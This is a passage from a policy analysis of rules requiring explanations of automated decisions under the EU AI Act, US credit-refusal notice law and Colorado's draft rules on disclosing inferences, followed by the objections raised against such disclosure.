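When people base a decision on a high-risk system's output, Article 86 of the EU's AI Act entitles the person affected to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Such an explanation would name a feature but not its link to a protected attribute. A 2026 amendment postponed the act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Article 86 is outside the chapter that contains those duties but relies on it to define which systems are high-risk, so whether people can already use the right is open to dispute.

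### Notices of credit refusals in the United States

A US lender that refuses an application must tell the applicant the specific reasons. The CFPB issued two circulars about how this duty applies to algorithms. One concerned complex models in general. In the other, CFPB (2023), the agency said that lenders may not pick a reason from its sample checklist that does not accurately describe why they refused the applicant.

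The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*), but the duty survives because a statute and a regulation impose it. The Massachusetts settlement, also from 2025, treats inaccurate reasons as a violation of both federal and state law. In January 2026, the CFPB and the Justice Department also withdrew a joint statement about lenders' use of immigration status, but lenders' underlying obligations did not change, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2026).

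An accurate notice from Earnest might have read "average loan default rate at your college". An applicant could have disputed the figure or complained that it was irrelevant to their own finances, but they could not have learned of any link to race from the notice.

### Colorado's duty to disclose inferences

Colorado's draft rules come closest to requiring a witness. In May 2026 the state replaced its 2024 AI law, which had never taken effect, with one covering systems that materially influence decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public services. According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), an organisation has 30 days after an unfavourable decision to describe the system's role in plain language. People can also correct wrong data and ask for human review. Only the state attorney general enforces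 the law, and until 2030 the attorney general must first give the organisation 60 days to fix a violation, where that is possible.

The duties begin on 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave that date on 20 November. A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the duties, according to *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), a May summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

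The attorney general must write the detailed rules. The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), contains an unusual requirement. If a main reason for a decision was an inference about the person, the organisation must identify the inference and the data behind it. In the draft's example, an employer rejects someone because of their inferred socioeconomic status. The notice must state this and add that the inference came from the person's employment history and location. (The department revised the draft on 6 October and took comments until 26 October.)

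Such a notice would reveal more than the European and federal rules require, because it lists what the system computed as well as its inputs. It would still omit that socioeconomic status may itself be a proxy for race. An organisation might also argue that its model infers nothing. The draft does not define "inference", and the women's college model never produces a value called "gender", so a notice that named only the college might comply. The question is harder for a neural network, where an auditor might find a set of activations that tracked applicants' sex and changed the decisions. The organisation would then have to decide whether this was an inference it must disclose.

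Another provision in the August draft, which requires organisations to accurately explain the main reasons for a decision, could have wider effects. Applied strictly, it would rule out many uses of large neural networks, because it is hard to establish what drives their outputs. But the draft also accepts "health condition information" as a sufficiently specific reason, which suggests that it requires little detail.

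The requirement to disclose inferences would not apply to ordinary loan refusals. Under the draft, a lender that sends the federal notice would have to add only some information about the system, the types and sources of data, and the applicant's rights. The inference requirement would apply to a bank's decision to send a debt to collections if federal law did not already require a notice.

### Objections to disclosure

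Business groups object to the cost and timetable of Colorado's draft rules on automated decision-making. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, points out that the final rules will appear shortly before they take effect and that the state has not estimated what compliance will cost. The Chamber wants at least twelve months between publication and the date the rules take effect. The attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but the Chamber replies that this promise is not binding. The complaint about the timetable is fair, but it is an argument for delaying the rules rather than against requiring disclosure. Consumer groups, including EPIC, want stronger rules.

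Companies also argue that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. Dun & Bradstreet argued this in Austria, where national law generally denied people access to their data if it would compromise a business secret. The EU court replied that protecting secrets must not lead to a refusal of all information. A company that claims a secret has to show the material to the regulator or the court, which decides how much the person may see. Colorado's August draft is more favourable to companies, since it lets them withhold a trade secret if they tell the person they have done so. A witness is easier to disclose than a whole model because it is only one part of the model. Knowing that a lender penalises a particular kind of college would do little to help a competitor copy the lender's scorecard.

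A fraud department might worry that explanations will help people cheat. Under the student-finance profile, a student who knew that the agency looked at distance could register at a friend's address in another city, but age, type of education and past college are much harder to fake. Much of the risk comes from naming the feature, which the laws on explanations already require. Adding that the feature is associated with migration background would not help anyone cheat. If even the feature's name is sensitive, an institution could show the witness to a regulator or an outside auditor rather than to every applicant.

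The hardest objection is that any measure of association needs data on protected attributes, and the GDPR restricts the collection of data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, though not on age or gender. The AI Act allows an exception where such data are strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but Holstege and colleagues say it is still uncertain how the two laws interact. Estimating the attribute from surnames avoids collecting it, but the Dutch student-finance case suggests this can understate the bias.

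In that case, the statistics office held the sensitive data and released only totals. Institutions could measure proxy use in a similar way, because the two halves of the 2017 definition need different data. The agency can calculate influence by swapping a component's results between students, without knowing anyone's background. To measure association, it can send the statistics office each student's result on that component. If both the result and the attribute are yes-or-no, the office needs to return only four counts, such as the number of students with a migration background whom the component singles out. The agency never learns any individual's background if the office withholds counts small enough to identify people. A private lender in the United States has no comparable office and would need a trusted third party that holds the sensitive data or can estimate it well.
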